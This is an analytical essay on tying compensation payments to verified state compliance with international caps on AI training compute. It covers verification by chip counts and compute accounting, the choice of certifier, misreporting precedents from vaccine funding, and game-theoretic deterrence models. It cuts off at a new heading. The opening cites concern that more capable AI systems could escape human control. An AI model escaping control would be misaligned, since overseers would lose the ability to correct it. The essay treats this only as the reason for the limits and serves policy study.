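# Linking compensation payments to verified compliance with AI training limits

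## Why states might be paid to accept AI training limits

An AI training limit is an agreed ceiling on the computation that anyone may use to build a new AI model. Some researchers want governments to adopt such limits by treaty because they expect that much more capable systems would escape human control. A country that complies gives something up, so its government may refuse to sign, or may sign and later stop complying. A treaty could address this by paying the country, and could make the payments conditional on inspectors confirming that it still keeps to the limit. Governments have previously paid one another to protect forests, phase out ozone-destroying chemicals and restrict nuclear programmes. No such scheme for AI is publicly known.

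### What the limit restricts

Developers train a modern AI model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it on specialised chips, while a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The computation this takes is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A training limit usually caps the total FLOP in a single training run.

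Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) built a detailed proposal on two such numbers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the coalition would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

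The ceiling is low enough to forbid training runs that developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Their coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. By a rough calculation, sixteen running at half that speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24.

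The same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year because researchers keep finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and would let the coalition change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A government that signs would accept the initial thresholds and the risk that a council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, will later lower them.

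*AI 2040: Plan A* takes a different approach. AI Futures Project, which earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*, offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers who debated the plan with AI Futures Project said it leaves room for many more data centres while slowing the discovery of better algorithms. If they are right, states would give up something quite different under Plan A than under the MIRI proposal, and a payment tied to FLOP per run would fit Plan A badly.

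### What a state gives up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would cede its technological lead, industry and financial markets would take losses, and inspections may leak secrets. These losses would fall unevenly. A country in second place would give up the chance to overtake the leader, which its government may value very highly. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country with no leading AI developer may lose less, because it might never have trained AI beyond the limits anyway.

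Other states have a reason to pay because a partial halt does not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Any state outside the agreement can therefore undo what its members achieve by holding back. All states share the safety gained when another state joins, but the joining state bears the burden of complying.

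Suppose that keeping the limit costs a state C each year and that the resulting reduction in danger is worth B a year to that state. If B is at least as large as C, the state should sign without payment. If C is larger, it needs at least C − B, and the other states gain by paying that much if their combined benefit from its restraint is greater. A state with a cost of $15 billion and a benefit of $5 billion would need at least $10 billion a year. That payment would give it a reason to join, but whether it then keeps the limit depends on what it could gain by breaking it.

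Most of the disagreement about paying states is about the size of B, the benefit a government expects from the limits. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks, which implies that B is large nearly everywhere. If so, compensation is mostly a waste, and it tempts governments that would have joined anyway to ask for payment. But a government that thinks the risk of extinction is overblown has a B close to zero, and will have to be paid or pressured to sign. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, so for now these doubtful governments matter a good deal. However, a government that does believe in the risk can pretend to doubt it in order to be paid.

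C is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on what the government compares keeping the limit with. If the alternative is training freely while every other state holds back, the government gives up a commanding lead. It gives up much less if every state would otherwise be racing, since its rivals would be training too, and it gives up nothing if MIRI is right that the race would end in human extinction. A negotiator who wants money will point to the lost lead. Payers can fairly reply that the state would have that lead only if the others held back.

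### Compensation, reward, sanction and relief

People often use "incentive" for several different arrangements. Take again the state with a net loss of $10 billion a year. Compensation covers that loss, and at $10 billion it leaves the state no worse off than if it had never signed. A reward is any payment beyond the loss, or a payment for good conduct that caused the state little loss, such as opening its data centres to inspectors ahead of schedule. A sanction punishes a state for its conduct by taking away something it would otherwise have had, such as low tariffs in a large market. Relief gives that thing back. It only returns the state to where it stood before the sanction, although the government may welcome it as if it were a reward. Only a party that has already imposed a sanction can offer relief.

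American controls on AI chips show how the same offer can look like a reward to one side and the end of a penalty to the other. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and in November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. If Washington offered to loosen these controls in return for a training limit, Beijing could call that relief from an unjust sanction, and would concede little for it. American officials speak of protecting a technological lead, so they would see better chips as a generous reward. That reward would be awkward, though, because better chips also make the limit easier to break.

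Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if those benefits are not enough. Neither benefit is a payment to compensate a state for its losses. AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A does not mention payments between states either.

A payment for any purpose can also be conditional or unconditional. An unconditional payment is due on signature or on a fixed date, whatever the recipient does next, while a conditional payment is due only if a specified event, the trigger, occurs. For a training limit, the natural trigger is a finding of compliance by a certifier, the body whose judgement releases the money. Unconditional payment avoids disputes over inspections and may suit costs that come all at once, such as scrapping chips on the first day, but it leaves the payer with nothing to withhold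 afterwards. Conditional payment lets the payer withhold money until the certifier finds compliance, but the recipient may lose money through a mistaken or dishonest finding and may ask for a larger sum to cover that risk.

A state that resumes training forfeits its compensation, but it also stops bearing the loss that the money covered. If it was receiving exactly $10 billion for a loss of exactly $10 billion, the two cancel out, and the threat to stop paying gives it no reason to comply. To give it one, the payment has to exceed the loss or be backed by a sanction.

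### Diplomacy in December 2026

No state had accepted a binding training limit by December 2026. The Trump administration had a voluntary accord with American companies, and the United States and China had recently begun a dialogue.

The accord concerns how companies supervise their own models. CNA (2026) reported that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to agree dates for carrying it out. The companies have until 31 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. None of these milestones caps the size of a training run.

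China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the US had held their first discussion of AI during economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to continue the dialogue with another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese outlet UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the November round. No result of that round appears to have become public by early December.

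The most substantial new understanding came from the two countries' leaders. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Nobody could attach a conditional payment to such a promise, because it has no text to interpret, nobody to certify compliance, and no settled definition of a "major" military action.

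Experts cited by VOA expected a mechanism for reporting incidents, far short of comprehensive governance of AI. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. There is some pressure in the other direction. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development. Her party had just won both chambers in the midterm elections.

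Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of the dialogue together, according to UDN, and preparations for the next went through the same trade channels. The two governments are also negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side. If either government wanted to exchange an economic benefit for a training limit, officials with authority over money would already be in the talks. There is no report of such an offer.

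### A worked example

There is no real contract to study, so this example is hypothetical. A payer, which might be a state, a coalition or a common fund, agrees to pay a recipient $60 billion over five years for accepting the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per training run. The payer divides the sum into 20 quarterly tranches, or separately released payments, of $3 billion each. It releases a tranche at the end of each quarter if the certifier reports that the recipient has complied. After two years of compliance, the recipient will have collected eight tranches, or $24 billion, with $36 billion still to come.

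The figures are round, ignore interest and inflation, and are not estimates of what a real government would demand. At $12 billion a year, the state that would lose $10 billion a year would be fully compensated and receive another $2 billion a year as a reward. A state that stood to lose $20 billion a year would reject the offer unless it planned to take the money and train anyway. The payer may not be able to tell these states apart when it signs. If it paid the full $60 billion at signing, it would have nothing left to withhold. Under the quarterly schedule, it risks $3 billion at a time and releases each payment only if the certifier finds that no training run under the recipient's control exceeded the ceiling.

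## What counts as verified compliance

In the worked example, $3 billion depends each quarter on a yes or no from the certifier. Inspections rarely give such a clear result. Inspectors might count every chip in 40 data centres, be unable to explain a week of activity in one of them, and hear a rumour about a forty-first. The most they could report is that a violation seems unlikely. Somebody would then have to decide whether that is enough to release the money.

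Arms control has the same difficulty. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, quotes US Secretary of State George Shultz's 1988 testimony on a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. Shultz said there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", but he judged the treaty's layers of procedures to be enough. A government can make such a judgement whenever it likes and revise it later, but a payment contract needs a written standard and a date by which the certifier must apply it.

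The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if the certifier is still undecided on that date. If the payer must pay unless the certifier has found a violation, the recipient gains by slowing the inspectors down. If the payer can withhold the money until the certifier has found compliance, the payer gains from delay, and so does any other government that wants the agreement to fail.

### What inspectors can certify

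Declared chips are the easiest to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin almost at once if governments let the inspectors in. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies, and current chips are not secure enough to prevent this. Visits and cameras are the safer choice for now when billions of dollars depend on the result.

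Inspectors who know where a chip is may not know what it is computing. Data centres would stay busy with permitted work, which inspectors would have to distinguish from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

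How hard this is depends heavily on the ceiling. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed can perform about 4 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a quarter, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, would take it little more than two days. The operator would have to account for over 97% of its chip-hours before inspectors could rule out a violation by arithmetic alone. A country with a million such chips would have to account for all but one part in 4,000. MIRI's ceiling is unusually low, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the research group Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals, and the four that set a strict ceiling put it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The same 10,000 chips would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

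Inspectors can test a log by re-running a sample of the work in it. Suppose that 2.5% of the entries are false and that re-running a false entry always exposes it. If inspectors re-run 100 entries chosen at random, they have a 92% chance of catching at least one false entry. Re-running the work requires the operator's code and data, which may be secret, and a computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

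Another approach limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training across many chips needs far more communication than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside. By the same rough arithmetic, 128 H100s would need six months of uninterrupted training to reach 10^24 FLOP. Checks take place every three months, so inspectors would have a chance to notice the run before it finished.

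Researchers disagree about how soon better tools will be ready. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today, but cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that some experts think verification hardware could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to base its first payments on visits, counts and cameras.

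Where monitoring cannot give enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten propose a cruder option, in which operators switch the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. A certifier could certify this now with some confidence. But the recipient would lose the permitted uses of those chips as well as the forbidden ones, so it would want more compensation. Poor verification technology therefore makes an agreement more expensive, even if everyone complies.

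### What inspectors may miss

An inspector can only watch the chips that somebody has declared or found. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the whole task into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape, which means making sure that monitored facilities do not break the agreement
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go into monitored facilities
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips outside the monitored facilities.

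They then ask which of these would fail first if the ceiling were lowered. Preventing escape would remain fairly reliable, because inspectors monitor each chip and can have a whole site shut down. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition would also remain reliable, because very few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

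As the training limit is lowered, detecting hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail, because a smaller facility is enough for a violation, and smaller facilities are more numerous and look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state is trying to hide them, even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

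The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from a single public study, in which a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limitation. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller data centres, but they would need to detect much smaller ones to enforce MIRI's ceiling, since even 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

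Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Public records already make this partly possible. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If all new chips went into monitored facilities, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would need to find it only once, when the state joined. The state's opening declaration therefore matters more than any later report, because a certifier that accepts a false declaration in the first quarter is likely to repeat the mistake in the next 19.

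Research on better algorithms is even harder to certify, because a small team can do it without an unusual number of chips. Harack and colleagues point out that a state may be able to show what one team is doing, but can hardly show that no other team is doing forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protection are likely to be effective, and both have strong precedents. A certifier could confirm that the interviews took place, but not that all forbidden research has stopped.

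A recipient might also keep every promise while researchers elsewhere made the ceiling obsolete. The parties could respond by lowering the ceiling, but then smaller hidden facilities would matter too, and the certifier would have a harder job before releasing the same $3 billion.

### Choosing the trigger

The claim that a recipient did not exceed the limit is a negative one. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence. Negotiators can address this imbalance when they choose the condition for payment, which could be access, the absence of any detected violation, or positive proof of compliance.

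Paying for access is simple because everyone can see whether the recipient lets inspectors into a site by the agreed hour. A government that opened its sites would be paid even if its records were untidy. However, it would also be paid if it opened every declared building while training somewhere else. A refusal doesn't prove guilt, either. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. A state with military secrets in its data centres might likewise refuse entry and lose money even though it complied with the training limit.

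If the payer releases the money whenever inspectors find no violation, the recipient has a reason to comply but also a reason to weaken inspections. It could argue for fewer visits, smaller samples and longer notice. Careless inspectors would find fewer violations than careful ones, so the payer would release more money. The contract would need to specify a minimum amount of inspection, such as how many sites inspectors must visit and how many log entries they must re-run, because otherwise the recipient could be paid without any inspection taking place.

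Positive proof puts the burden on the recipient, which must account for its chips or lose the tranche. This rewards good records and investment in equipment that makes checking easier. It also takes advantage of the finite supply of chips. As Harack and colleagues note, the more of a country's computing power inspectors can account for, the less is left for a violation. But the recipient can account perfectly for its declared chips and leave others out. The payer can also cheat, by demanding more proof to avoid paying $3 billion.

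A state could prove its compliance without revealing all its secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that the recipient's data centre record cryptographic commitments as it works. These are digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change to the data. The recipient would then bring the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Agreed-upon software would check the data against the fingerprints, test whether the work was permitted, and release only the result. No existing system does all this, but Harack and colleagues think something close to it is possible with current hardware.

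These triggers work better together. A quarterly tranche could require that inspectors entered every site they asked to enter, that the recipient accounted for an agreed share of its declared chip-hours, and that the certifier had no confirmed evidence of a forbidden run anywhere. It is fairly clear whether each condition has been met. But a recipient that met all three might still have undeclared chips, so the certifier would mislead the payer by reporting only that the country had complied.

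### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose each quarterly check has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping payment to a recipient that has complied. Over five years, or 20 checks, the recipient would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of at least one wrongful stop. If the payer never made up the missed payments, the recipient would lose an average of 0.4 of a tranche, or $1.2 billion. A cautious government would add at least that much to its price.

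This calculation treats the errors as independent, but they may not be. If the monitoring equipment always misread some legal kind of work, recipients that did such work would lose payments repeatedly, while others might never lose one.

Nobody knows what the real error rate would be. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring leads to other work being misidentified as AI training. Programs that classify what chips are doing have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when operators cooperated, and researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who try to deceive them. At that accuracy, a data centre that ran 1,000 jobs in a quarter could expect about 50 wrong labels. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which jobs to audit, but such labels are a poor basis for withholding $3 billion.

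Requiring a second, independent check before payments stop would protect the recipient from false alarms. If the second check wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, the quarterly error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of a wrongful stop in five years would fall to about 4%. But more real violations would also go unpenalized. If each check catches 90% of violations, both checks will catch only 81%. A recipient tempted to cheat will weigh its chance of getting away with it, so the lower detection rate could matter more to the payer than the false alarms.

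When violations are rare, most alarms may be false even if the checks are good. If recipients are cheating in 100 of 10,000 quarterly checks, a certifier that catches 90% of violations and has a 2% false-alarm rate would raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. More than two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong, but only about one in 1,000 of its clean reports would miss a violation. An alarm from monitoring equipment is therefore a good reason to send inspectors back, but weak grounds for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

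### When recipients supply the figures

Accepting a recipient's own reports could save the payer a lot of trouble, but there is more reason to doubt those reports once money depends on them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests self-reporting as one possible early step towards AI verification, though it says this cannot replace external oversight.

In 2000 GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, offered governments a fixed payment for each additional child immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It paid $20 a child, according to the Center for Global Development, and relied on the governments' own figures. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) compared official statistics from African countries with independent household surveys and concluded that governments misreported to GAVI. The Center for Global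 Development's summary of their research, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, puts the resulting overestimate of vaccination coverage at 5% across 41 countries.

An earlier study had suggested that such errors could be expensive. It estimated that GAVI had paid governments $290 million when the surveys justified only $150 million, according to HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged*. David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive", and wanted researchers to find out why surveys and official records disagree. His caution was reasonable, because official figures have also exceeded survey results for vaccines that earned no such bonus. Poor record-keeping therefore probably explains part of the gap.

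According to a Washington Post report quoted in Malaria Matters, GAVI checked governments' figures by having auditors follow the records in four health districts per country. The earlier study still found over-reporting in two out of three countries. Such an audit can show that a ministry added up its clinics' figures correctly, but it may not reveal that the clinics' figures were wrong. Similarly, inspectors could confirm that a government's report matches its data centres' logs without learning whether the logs are accurate.

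Governments can also be deceived by their own institutions. Sandefur and Glassman found this in primary schools, where official enrolment figures diverged from survey results after governments replaced fees with a grant for each pupil. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, the gap grew by roughly 10 percentage points, from 2.4. If a government shared its AI compensation with companies that reported compliance, the companies would have a similar reason to mislead it, and the government might pass on false figures in good faith.

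Household surveys help because the people who collect the data gain nothing from reporting more vaccinations. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) argued that donors who pay for results need strong verification and that it was becoming more feasible. Surveyors can visit a sample of homes and look for children who missed their vaccinations, but inspectors have no list of hidden data centres to sample from. The nearest equivalent is chip manufacturers' sales records, which inspectors could compare with what each state declares. The manufacturers would not receive the compensation, though they might have commercial reasons to keep sales quiet.

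### Who should certify

The payer is the quickest certifier to set up, since it already has satellites and intelligence agencies. But it saves $3 billion every time it finds a violation, so a recipient would have good reason to distrust its findings. The payer might also be too lenient if it feared that an accusation would make the agreement collapse. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn what another state is computing without that state's cooperation, so the payer cannot certify compliance alone.

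A political council could consider matters that inspectors cannot, such as whether a small breach was accidental. But its members would also consider their alliances and trade. If the United States or China received compensation under the MIRI proposal, it would be voting on its own payment in a council of two. A unanimity rule would let it block any finding against itself, while majority voting on a larger council would favour whichever side had more allies.

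A technical agency would have more expertise and could treat similar cases alike. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and uses on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari argues that AI monitoring equipment should meet a standard like the IAEA's, under which tampering need not be impossible but must leave evidence. This suits a payment contract because it is much easier to establish whether a seal is broken than what a state intended. However, an agency depends on governments for its budget and access, and its staff may hesitate to make a finding that could end the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that rivals may struggle to find any third party they all trust. Automated checks in a neutral data centre would reduce the need for trust, but they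 could test only the records submitted to them.

Negotiators could have the agency report whether the recipient had met each condition, and have the contract state in advance which reports release the money. The council could overturn a result only by a large majority and before a fixed date. The payer could submit intelligence but would have no vote. Negotiators would also be wise to keep the agency's budget independent of its findings, or its inspectors would have a financial incentive to misreport, like the health ministries that GAVI paid.

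## When losing payments outweighs the gain from a violation

A government that is thinking of breaking a training limit has to weigh what it would gain against the money it might lose. It also has to guess how likely the certifier is to find out. These three quantities give a simple condition for when conditional payment deters a secret violation. (Openly threatening to resume training in order to get more money is a separate problem.)

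### The basic condition

Let V be the money the payer still owes the recipient, and let G be the value of everything the recipient would gain from a violation. Let q be the probability that the certifier detects the violation in time to stop the money. A recipient that complies collects V. A recipient that violates gains G and still collects V if nobody notices, so on average it gets G + (1 − q)V. Complying is at least as good if V ≥ G + (1 − q)V, which simplifies to:

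qV ≥ G

In the worked example, V starts at $60 billion, which deters violations worth up to $30 billion if q is 0.5 and up to $6 billion if q is 0.1. V shrinks as the payer releases tranches, so the same inspections deter less near the end of the schedule.

G includes the cost that the recipient avoids by no longer complying with the limits. For the state that loses $10 billion a year by complying, that saving alone would be worth $50 billion over five years. The threat of losing $60 billion in payments would deter a violation only if q were at least 83%.

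An unconditional payment adds nothing to deterrence. If the payer owes V whether or not the recipient complies, the recipient gets V by complying and G + V by violating. V cancels out, so the recipient complies only if it has nothing to gain from a violation. The money may have persuaded it to sign, but even $600 billion paid on those terms would give it no reason to comply with the limit afterwards.

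*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives an example of how conditional payments can change incentives. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both score 0 if both cooperate and −1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it scores −2 and the other scores 1, so each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Suppose each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates. A player that refuses while its partner cooperates then pays 1 and ends up with 0, the same as if it had cooperated. A player that cooperates while its partner refuses receives 1 and ends up with −1, the same as if it had refused. Any larger payment would make cooperation the better choice. When both cooperate, the payments cancel and both still score 0. Unconditional payments would also cancel, but each player would still do better by refusing to cooperate.

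The players in that example can see who cooperated, but certifiers sometimes miss violations and sometimes report ones that didn't happen. False alarms are unfair to the recipient and also weaken deterrence. If a complying recipient has a probability f of losing the money anyway, the condition becomes (q − f)V ≥ G. A certifier that stopped payments at random would deter nobody, because f would equal q. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.1, payments of $60 billion deter violations worth up to $24 billion, compared with $30 billion if there were no false alarms.

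### Why a pause makes breakout easier

A recipient that broke the limits would risk more than its payments, because other states could resume training too, which would take away much of what it hoped to gain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this response in a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both agree to halt research that makes AI more capable, but either could attempt a breakout, meaning a secret advance to gain a lead before the other responds. If monitors detect the breakout within the response window, which is the time the other country has to respond, that country restarts its own programme and the two race.

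Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units:

- If both countries pause, each gets C = 2.5. (C here stands for cooperation, not the cost of keeping the limit.)
- A country whose breakout goes undetected gets T = 3.2.
- If both race, each gets R = 1.0.
- A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6.

These values come from assumptions about risk and power. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the resulting world is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing AI reduces it by 0.8. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

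A country that attempts a breakout gets R if monitors detect it in time and T if they do not. On average, this is no better than cooperating if the probability of timely detection, q, is at least (T − C)/(T − R), which is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The threshold is low because a failed breakout leaves the country so much worse off. At that threshold, a country that tried anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, so governments would need better monitoring to protect themselves from a reckless rival as well as a calculating one.

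Deterring a violation gets harder the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's model, each country's stock of computing power doubles every six months even while both keep the pause. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch a leader that kept the pause. If the follower waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

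Monitors would then have less time to find a secret programme. Gan assumes that they find one at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Keeping that chance at 32% requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and either country would rather race than spend more than C − R = 1.5 on it. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would refuse to pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain cooperation even at the start.

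If the countries instead kept monitoring at its initial level, the same formula gives a chance of detecting a breakout in time that falls from 32% to 24% after one year and 17% after two. The average value of attempting a breakout would rise from 2.5 to about 2.8, while cooperation would still be worth 2.5, so a country could profit by waiting and then cheating.

Gan chose these inputs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag is reasonable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The 12-month catch-up time is more doubtful. Gan takes it from AI Futures Project and explains that the follower depends on ideas that spread from the leader, which become less useful as the gap closes. But Scher and colleagues estimated around six months.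 If they are right, the window would be shorter than 6.89 months from the first day, and no agreement would hold at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. I would not treat month 18.9 as a forecast of when a treaty would fail.

The deadline also depends on the stock of chips growing during the pause. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, Gan's date would move from month 18.9 to 10.9. An agreement that froze the stock would remove this cause of the shrinking window, but it would restrict the recipient more and probably require larger payments.

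### Adding a payment

Gan's game contains no payments between countries. The calculations below add one to it, and they are not Gan's own results.

Suppose the follower receives a payment s, in the same units as the other payoffs, and loses all of it if monitors detect a breakout. Cooperation is then worth C + s to the follower, an undetected breakout T + s, and a detected breakout still R. The detection probability needed to deter a breakout falls to (T − C)/(T − R + s). At s = 1, that is 0.7/3.2, or 21.9%.

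If the leader funds the payments, it has less incentive to comply. Cooperation is then worth only C − s to the leader and an undetected breakout T − s, but if monitors catch it cheating, the agreement ends and it no longer has to pay. The detection probability needed to deter the leader therefore rises to (T − C)/(T − R − s), or 58.3% at s = 1. Its gain from the agreement also falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which leaves it much less willing to pay for monitoring.

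Negotiators could solve part of this problem by requiring the leader to keep paying after it violates the agreement. The detection probability needed to deter the leader would return to 31.8%, but the leader would still gain only 0.5 from the agreement. With Gan's other inputs, even a small payment from the leader would end cooperation sooner, because the leader's monitoring budget would shrink faster than the follower's temptation to violate.

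Outside funding avoids this. If other states pay the follower, the leader's payoffs do not change, and the follower has more to lose. The table compares the three cases at s = 1.

| Who pays the follower | Detection needed to deter the follower | Detection needed to deter the leader | Leader's gain from the agreement | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Gan) | 31.8% | 31.8% | 1.5 | 18.9 |
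| The leader | 21.9% | 58.3% | 0.5 | Never |
| An outside fund | 21.9% | 31.8% | 1.5 | About 30 |

The extra year or so in the last row depends on Gan's assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. Gan also tries a version in which that window shrinks as computing power grows. In that version, cooperation ends at month 12.4 because the leader can no longer be trusted, and paying the follower would not extend it. The fund would have to pay the leader too, or help both countries pay for monitoring.

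If monitoring stayed at its initial level, the payment needed to deter the follower would rise from zero on the first day to about 0.7 after one year and 2.0 after two. Meanwhile, the money still unpaid in the worked example would fall from $60 billion to $36 billion.

The dollar value of one of these units is hard to estimate. A payment of s = 1 is two-thirds of what each country gains by cooperating instead of racing. If a government valued that gain at $90 billion, s = 1 would be the $60 billion of the worked example. If it valued the gain at $1 trillion, $60 billion would be only s = 0.09. The payment would then have little effect on its decision whether to cheat, because it would lower the detection probability needed for deterrence only slightly, from 31.8% to 30.6%.

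Payment could matter more where the other country would not respond to a violation. In Gan's much higher-risk case, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart is not credible until month 6.1, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower before then. A threat to stop paying is easier to believe, because the payer saves money by carrying it out. But if losing the payment is the follower's only penalty, it complies only if qs ≥ T − C, which is the basic condition again. With the payoffs used above, a payment of s = 1 would require a detection probability of at least 70%, and a payment below 0.7 would fail even if detection were certain.

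### When a breakout looks decisive

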